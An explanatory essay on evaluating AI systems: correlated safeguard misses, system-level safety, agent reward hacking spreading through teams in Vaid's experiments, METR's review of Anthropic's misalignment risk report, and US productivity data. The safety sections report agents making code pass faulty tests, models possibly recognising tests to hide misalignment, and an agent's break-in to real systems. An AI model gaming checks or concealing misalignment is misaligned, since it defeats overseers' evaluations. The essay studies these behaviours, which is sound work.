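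Cheating on everyday tasks may still be a warning about more serious situations. Cawley (2026) reports this argument about Gray Swan's results in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic found some evidence for it, as models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But nobody has a formula for converting a 4 percent cheating rate on office tasks into the chance that a model will sabotage something important.

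### When safeguards fail together

Developers usually add filters so that a model failure alone doesn't lead to harm. As with Radpour's researcher and AI assistant, the benefit of a second check depends on how often both checks miss the same cases. Suppose one filter checks requests, another checks replies, and each misses 1 percent of harmful cases. Together they miss 0.01 percent if their misses are independent, but 1 percent if they miss exactly the same cases.

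If each safeguard misses a share m of harmful cases, and φ is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = m² + φm(1 − m)

A small correlation is enough to remove most of the benefit that independence would give.

| Correlation between misses | Share that both miss | Cases that get through, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 109 |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 505 |
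| 1 | 1% | 1,000 |

Different safeguards' misses are probably somewhat correlated. Two filters may have learned from the same examples, or may be versions of the same model. Both may misclassify a request in an unusual language or on an obscure subject. Attackers also look for requests that get past every safeguard, so misses may overlap more in real attacks than in a random test.

Developers can avoid assuming that the two safeguards fail independently by running both on the same cases and counting the cases that both miss. But this requires a much larger test. Showing that one filter misses no more than 1 percent of cases takes about 300 trials without a miss, while showing that a pair misses no more than 0.01 percent takes about 30,000.

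### Reliable parts and unsafe systems

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that an accident can happen even when no part of a system fails. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the lander's legs probably triggered a false signal as they unfolded during the descent, which the software read as a touchdown, causing it to shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs had unfolded as designed, and the software had met its requirements.

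Leveson distinguishes reliability, which means that a part does what its specification says, from safety, which means that the system doesn't cause accidents. AI agents could each be reliable and still form an unsafe system. Suppose one agent refunds any customer with an open complaint, and another opens a complaint whenever a payment is reversed. Each could pass every test of its own instructions, but together they would refund the same customer again and again.

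A system can also be safe even if one of its parts is unreliable. For example, a model that crashes whenever someone asks it for help with a weapon is unreliable, but the crash prevents harm.

Models and filters are still worth testing separately, because failed parts cause many accidents and tests of parts give numbers that help decide what to fix. Leveson's method traces how interactions could lead to an accident but doesn't estimate how likely each one is, which is a real drawback for anyone choosing between two expensive safeguards. But passing separate tests doesn't justify calling the whole system safe, because those tests would have missed the lander's fault and the endless refunds.

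### Whether safety is a property of the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar argument to misuse. Their best-known example is a phishing email, which tricks people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. A model asked to write a persuasive message to a company's staff can't determine whether the sender is the company or a criminal. The text may be identical in both cases, and the danger comes from the link and the sender.

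They conclude that trying to make the model refuse every misuse will either block legitimate work or fail to stop criminals. Email filters and browsers that warn about dangerous websites are often better defences. A red team that gets a model to write a convincing scam email has therefore shown little about how many people will lose money.

Anthropic's four incidents also show that the safety of a model's actions depends heavily on the setting. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. In such a test, the model is supposed to break into a simulated company, which would be a crime if a person did it to a real one. No test of the model alone would have found the configuration mistake.

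There are two good replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. First, some outputs are dangerous in almost any setting, such as a complete and workable plan for a biological weapon, and society may have no later safeguard as good as the model's refusal. Second, their argument works best when a person intends the harm, but an agent can take a harmful step that nobody asked for, such as deleting another team's file to finish its job.

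Gray Swan's results support the second reply. Different models behaved very differently in the same 25 scenarios, which would not have happened if safety depended only on the setting. A more defensible claim is that the failure rate depends on the model and the setting together, so it can't be determined from either one alone.

### When agents see each other's work

A model's behaviour can also change because other models are present. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. The agents worked on programming tasks that each had one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. They had instructions to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task properly. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test anyway.

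Most experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of four or 16, where they could read what their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because agents weren't randomly assigned to see one. A problem that led one agent to cheat may have led its teammates to cheat even if they hadn't seen the first cheat. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled what agents saw and still found very large effects. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent for the same model, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra.

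The 44 percent starting point probably reflects one sentence in the instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents with no one else's work to look at, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when they didn't. Testing single agents without the sentence would have given little indication of how a team would behave with it.

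An experiment by Vaid illustrates Leveson's distinction. Vaid replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer, which rejected 171 of 172 cheats, so judged on its own it was more than 99 percent reliable. But the rejected work stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated too. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the cheating from spreading.

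Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours, without any label showing whether it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always worked honestly. Among the rest, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one. Over four rounds, the share cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent.

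An evaluator who extrapolated from agents working without such neighbours would have predicted far less cheating. In a separate experiment, 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when they had no earlier work to look at. At that rate, two or three of the 191 ordinary agents in a network would have cheated, but about 57 did. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share who cheated stayed at 12 percent, or about 23 agents.

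Cheating did not always spread, however. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rules. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so this result doesn't prove that Anthropic's models are immune. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results are strong evidence that group behaviour can differ from individual behaviour, but they don't give a general rate of cheating for agent teams.

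### METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment

A developer has to combine all these kinds of evidence to judge the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It adds that if such misalignment existed, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

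METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models had probably been low in July. But they attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to alignment training or safeguards. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

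Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led METR's reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR says none of its conclusions were changed.

Some of Anthropic's claims could also be wrong for the same reason. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If they do, a model could hide both its capabilities and its misalignment from the tests for each. Multiplying the small probabilities that each claim is wrong, as if they were independent, would then underestimate the risk.

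The reason METR found most convincing is also becoming harder to check. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model made poor choices on an open-ended task. But an argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous has to be made again for each stronger model.

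Better tests of alignment would reduce dependence on that argument, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the benchmarks.

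Greater access may help outsiders judge such claims. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, this time considering the risk from their use in AI research. But it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

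## Measuring at the level of the claim, and reading aggregate figures correctly

People also make the opposite mistake when they see that national productivity has hardly changed and conclude that AI tools don't work. This is close to the ecological fallacy, because it uses a figure for the whole economy to judge what happens to the people in it. It also ignores that the tools may have reached only a small part of the economy.

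### How large an effect has to be before it shows

Suppose AI makes 10 percent of all working hours 5 percent more productive. National output per hour then rises by 0.5 percent, or 0.17 percentage points a year if the change takes three years. American labour productivity varies by much more than that for other reasons. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics series *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), it grew by 2.0 percent in 2021, fell by 1.6 percent in 2022, and grew by 2.3, 3.0 and 2.2 percent in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

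Those five figures have a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Even if normal variation were only one point a year, and independent from year to year, it would add up to about 1.7 points over three years (√3), more than three times AI's half a point. The effect would have to reach about 3.5 percent to be twice as large as that variation. AI would then have to make the affected hours 35 percent more productive, or make 70 percent of all hours 5 percent more productive.

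Flat national productivity is therefore good evidence against very large gains from AI, but only weak evidence against modest ones. If AI had made the whole workforce 10 percent more productive in three years, the gain would appear in the national figures unless something else had offset it.

### Solow's paradox and the J-curve

Economists had the same argument about computers. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, an observation now known as Solow's paradox. The gains appeared later. According to the economist Chad Syverson, U.S. labour productivity grew by nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, about twice its pace in the 2010s.

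Syverson explains such delays partly with the productivity J-curve. The training and reorganisation that a new technology requires are investments, but national accounts seldom count them as such. The accounts include the wages of the people doing the reorganisation but not the value of what those people produce.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. It assigns five of them to reorganise the work for a year, and afterwards all 100 workers together produce 108 units a year.

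| Year | Measured output | Output including the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 |
| During | 95 | 100 |
| After | 108 | 108 |

Measured productivity falls by 5 percent and then rises by almost 14 percent, while true productivity stays flat and then rises by 8 percent. Measured total factor productivity (TFP) remains too high after the redesign because statisticians don't count the redesign as capital. They attribute all eight extra units to greater efficiency, whereas if the firm had bought a machine instead, they would attribute part of the increase to the machine.

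Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock found that for earlier technologies, measured productivity could understate true productivity for well over a decade, with a cumulative error of more than 10 percent. But measured productivity also dips when a firm spends heavily on a tool that never pays off. Since low productivity could be a sign of either an early success or a failure, anyone who appeals to the J-curve needs separate evidence that firms are making the investments it describes and that the early investors are starting to gain.

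Some informal evidence of this kind appears in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It reports that Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, divides firms into three groups. Some have become less productive because they hired people to explore AI and haven't yet learned to use it well. Most barely use it. Perhaps 10 percent have worked out how to use it and gained a lot.

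A small average gain can conceal larger gains at some firms and losses at others. If 10 percent of firms gain 20 percent, 30 percent lose 5 percent and the rest don't change, the average gain is 0.5 percent.

Executives report larger gains than researchers can find in measures such as company revenue. Federal Reserve researchers attribute this gap to delays before the extra output appears, according to Fortune (2026). The executives may also be overestimating the gains, as the developers in METR's study did.

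### The latest American figures

U.S. productivity is growing, so the main dispute is whether AI is causing the growth. According to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, and was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier. The bureau's first estimate of that yearly increase, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points lower. That revision is almost twice the yearly effect of AI in the example with 10 percent of hours.

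Unlike labour productivity, TFP doesn't rise simply because workers have more equipment. In 2025 output rose by 2.6 percent and combined inputs by 1.7 percent, so TFP grew by 0.8 percent (the figures are rounded), according to BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). The TFP series in BLS's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) grew by 1.6 percent in 2023 and 1.5 percent in 2024.

The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) also adjusts for utilisation, which is how hard firms work the staff and equipment they already have. A restaurant that fills its empty tables produces more per waiter without any new technology.

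| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Labour productivity | End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| Labour productivity | End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| TFP | 2025 | 0.8% |
| TFP | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 1.1% |
| TFP adjusted for utilisation | Year to second quarter of 2026 | −0.4% |

Labour productivity is growing faster than in the 2010s, but at close to its average rate since 1947. The adjusted series is very noisy, with annualised growth of 2.35 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and −2.19 percent in the second quarter of 2026, so the last row doesn't mean that technology got worse.

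### Whether AI explains the faster growth

Large policy decisions depend on AI's effect on productivity. Fed chairman Kevin Warsh has argued that AI could let the economy grow faster without worsening inflation, which might allow lower interest rates (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office added an AI productivity gain to its forecasts. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a figure of about $300 billion for the change in federal borrowing over ten years when productivity growth changes lastingly by 0.1 percentage points.

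The timing suggests that AI didn't start the acceleration. Syverson dates it to mid-2022, when AI investment was still small and the pandemic had been followed by a wave of new businesses and job changes. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judge that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far and that the faster growth mostly reflects earlier causes, though they expect large effects eventually. AI could also be sustaining the faster growth even if something else started it.

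CSIS proposes that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since let their workforces shrink, which would raise output per hour without any new technology. In its comparison across industries, none of six measures of AI exposure, including one based on about two million Claude conversations, predicted where growth in hours slowed after 2022 or where productivity accelerated up to 2024. But hours slowed most in the industries that had held on to the most workers.

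Part of that last result may be regression to the mean. If an industry's hours were unusually high in 2021 for any reason, including a measurement error, they would tend to grow more slowly afterwards. CSIS acknowledges that its null result for AI can't exclude large effects at individual firms. It claims to rule out effects big enough to move whole industries by 2024, but that period came before the coding agents of 2025 and 2026.

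Syverson's comparison of sectors uses data up to 2025 and is a little more favourable to AI. Sectors that had adopted more AI contributed more to the acceleration, but the relationship could be due to chance. Excluding retail, which sped up a lot while using little AI, more than doubles the strength of the relationship, but Syverson warns against dropping a sector simply because it doesn't fit. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy overall. This is what one would expect if AI helps, but a single sector can't show how much AI has added nationally.

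Economists also interpret investment differently. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) links faster growth in output per hour since 2023 to investment and higher utilisation. CSIS counts investment as evidence against a technology boom, because capital has grown more slowly than it did from 2013 to 2019. Both can be right because annual growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points, so each worker could have more capital even though total capital grew more slowly.

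The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that assumes the economy switches between long periods of fast and slow growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the estimated chance of being in a fast period was 57 percent based on labour productivity, but only 21 percent based on total factor productivity (TFP). The model gave similarly mixed signals with data ending in 1997, when a real boom was under way. This is a good reason not to dismiss the possibility of an AI boom, but the comparison would be more informative if the paper also showed how often the same mixed signals appeared when no boom followed.

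AI has probably contributed something to the faster growth in labour productivity, but not most of it. Furman guesses that AI has added about 0.5 percentage points in total since 2019. If labour productivity had kept growing at 1.5 percent a year instead of 2.3 percent, it would now be roughly 5 percent lower, so by Furman's guess AI accounts for about a tenth of the improvement.

### Randomising teams and firms

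Nobody can observe the same national economy without AI, but researchers can get closer to measuring system-level effects by randomising larger units. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way people affect each other. If programmers share reviewers, for example, a trial should assign the tool to whole teams and compare what the teams release, so that the result includes any delay while work waits for review. A trial that randomises whole firms also measures the effects of reorganising, but not what happens to prices once every competitor has the tool.

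Such trials need many units. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = 16 × (s/d)²

units, where d is the effect and s is the standard deviation between units. Suppose growth in sales per employee has a standard deviation of 20 points across firms. Detecting a 5 percent gain takes about 256 firms in each group, and detecting a 1 percent gain takes 6,400. Hiring more employees at each firm doesn't reduce these numbers much. The guidelines recommend a stricter significance level of 0.5 percent for new claims about AI, which requires about 70 percent more firms.

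The Kenyan experiment with an AI adviser randomised firms, since each of its 640 participants owned a small business. If half of them got the adviser, the trial could reliably detect an average effect of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, before any adjustment for earlier results. The lack of a significant average effect therefore doesn't rule out a gain that many owners would welcome.

Groups of AI agents are much easier to randomise than firms. But for a claim about how networks behave, Vaid's 12 networks of 256 agents each are closer to 12 observations than to 3,072.

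### Varying how many people have the tool

The French job-placement experiment could detect harm to people outside the programme because it used a saturation design, which randomly varies the share of people treated in each market. Comparing untreated people across markets with different treated shares identifies the spillover. If some markets have full access and others none, comparing them identifies the total effect of universal adoption within a market.

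The relevant sample size is again the number of markets, and even with 235 of them, the French experiment left much uncertain. The résumé trial could have used this design by giving the writing tool to a quarter of newcomers in some job categories and three-quarters in others. But the categories would have to be fairly separate, because if translators can also bid for editing jobs, the spillover reaches the comparison markets too.

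### Introducing a tool in stages

A company that can't permanently withhold a tool from anyone may still be able to introduce it to teams in random order and compare those that have it with those still waiting. The study of customer-support agents made a similar comparison, but it measured the agents' output, not the firm's. To measure the effect on the firm, researchers would introduce the tool branch by branch, again in random order, and compare the branches' sales or costs. The precision of the estimate would depend mainly on the number of branches and how long they wait.

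When branches of a firm get a tool at different times, a common way of analysing the data can hide a gain that grows over time. Suppose branch A gets the tool in January and its output rises by 10 percent, then by another 10 points in February as staff learn. Branch B gets the tool in February and also gains 10 percent. An analyst who uses A as the comparison for B in February sees two equal increases and concludes that the tool did nothing. Comparing B only with branches that don't have the tool yet avoids this error.

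A staged introduction also stops being informative once everyone has the tool. If the introduction takes six months and reorganisation takes three years, the study will mostly measure the dip in the J-curve.

### Tracking incidents after release

Counting incidents in the deployed system is the nearest equivalent, for harms, to measuring a firm's sales. A useful incident rate needs counts of the incidents and of the occasions on which one could have happened, and an estimate of how many incidents nobody noticed.

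Two independent ways of finding incidents can be used to estimate the total number, including those that neither found. Suppose automatic monitoring finds 60 incidents and user reports reveal 40, with 12 in both sets. Monitoring caught 12 of the 40 reported incidents, or 30 percent. If it caught the same share of all incidents, the total is about 60/0.3 = 200, of which only 88 are known. If monitoring and users both tend to notice the most obvious incidents, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low.

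Comparing incident rates over time requires more incidents than developers usually have. An 80 percent chance of detecting that a rate has doubled between two equal periods requires about 23 incidents in the first and 46 in the second. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins to real systems and found four. That is enough to show that such incidents happen, but not whether they are becoming more common.

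### Risk models for catastrophes

Researchers can't wait for a series of catastrophes to estimate the risk of one, so they use quantified risk models, which divide a possible disaster into steps, estimate each one and combine the estimates. Some estimates come from tests and past incidents, and experts supply the rest. GovAI's model of bioterrorism is an example. Cyberattacks illustrate the method well because ordinary attacks are common enough to provide a baseline.

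The following model of extortion attacks on companies uses invented numbers. Without AI, 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected loss is 100 × 20 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $200 million a year.

A new AI model then does well on a set of cybersecurity tests. Experts use the results to estimate the factor by which each number would change, with a range they are 90 percent sure contains the true factor.

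| Part of the model | Middle estimate | Range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | × 1.5 | 1 to 2.25 | Judgement |
| Attempts per group | × 2 | 1 to 4 | Judgement |
| Chance of success | × 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.9 | Tests and judgement |
| Loss per success | × 1 | 0.5 to 2 | Judgement |

Multiplying the middle estimates gives 4.5, which raises the expected loss to $900 million. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent range for the total runs from about $300 million to $2.7 billion.

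If better tests established that the third multiplier was exactly 1.5, the range would barely change, to between about $310 million and $2.6 billion, because that multiplier accounts for only 4 percent of the uncertainty on the logarithmic scale. The rest depends on what criminals choose to do and how much damage they cause, which tests of a model don't measure. Even the third multiplier is partly a judgement about how test scores carry over to real networks.

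The independence assumption is also a judgement. If the experts are too pessimistic about AI in general, all four estimates could be too high at once. The loss would be $120 million if every multiplier were at the bottom of its range, which is less than without AI, and about $6.8 billion if every multiplier were at the top.

A risk model is still useful when most of its inputs are guesses. In this example, it shows that a survey of how criminals use AI would reduce the uncertainty more than another benchmark would. It also helps two people who disagree about the total find the step they disagree about. Researchers can also compare forecasts from models of common cyberattacks with the next year's losses, which they can't do for a pandemic that has never happened.

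To turn an estimate into a decision, a company also needs a risk tolerance, the highest probability of a given harm that it will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. Many policies used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

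The scores assess companies' written policies rather than their conduct, and some policies have changed since. But without a stated risk tolerance, a company can wait until it sees an estimate of $900 million to decide whether that is too much. Stelling and colleagues want companies to specify in advance what level of protection each level of measured capability requires, and to justify the link with a risk model.

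### Stating the scope of a result

The guidelines for AI trials offer a sentence template for reporting results. It has slots for the population and task, the kind of AI access, the effect size with its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison and the period. A final clause states where the result would need more evidence. According to the guidelines, a claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes further than its study allows.

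In METR's first developer trial, permission to use AI tools in early 2025 increased the time per task by 19 percent (2 to 39 percent), compared with working without AI, among 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. Applying this result to other developers, newer tools or whole companies requires additional evidence. The trial doesn't support the broader claim that "AI makes programmers slower", which leaves out the people, the tools and the period.

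The guidelines also list what each kind of validity does and doesn't allow researchers to conclude. A well-run randomised trial can show that access to AI caused a difference, for example, but not why, or whether the difference will last beyond the study. The guidelines haven't yet been tested to see whether following them improves research, and they cover only experiments on people. A forecast of national growth or catastrophic risk can't fit the template however careful it is. Such claims need a different statement, which should give the following:

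- the level at which someone measured something;
- the level of the claim;
- the bridging assumptions between them;
- the range of results under rival assumptions.

The consultancy Capital Economics, for example, wrote that a surge in U.S. productivity in the third quarter of 2025 suggested that the AI boom was providing lasting benefits beyond the value of investment in data centres. Output per hour had grown at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in that quarter and by 1.9 percent over the year.

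The figure measures national output per hour, but the claim is about how much AI contributed to it and for how long. The figure supports the claim only if we assume that the surge wasn't noise, that productivity would have grown more slowly without AI, and that the gain will persist. The consultancy compared the figure with figures for other rich countries and for the decade before the pandemic, but neither comparison separates the effect of AI from the effects of other changes in the United States.

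The range depends heavily on the baseline. Capital Economics put productivity growth before the pandemic at around 1 percent a year, which leaves up to 0.9 points that AI could account for. The official rate of 1.5 percent for 2007 to 2019 leaves only 0.4 points. If firms were shedding workers they didn't need, as CSIS argues, AI's contribution could be close to zero. The quarterly figures also leave it unclear whether the benefit is lasting, because the San Francisco Fed's measure of labour productivity grew at annual rates of only 2.3, 0.1 and 1.2 percent in the next three quarters. The data could support the claim that U.S. output per hour rose by 1.9 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and that AI may have contributed anything from none of this to about half.
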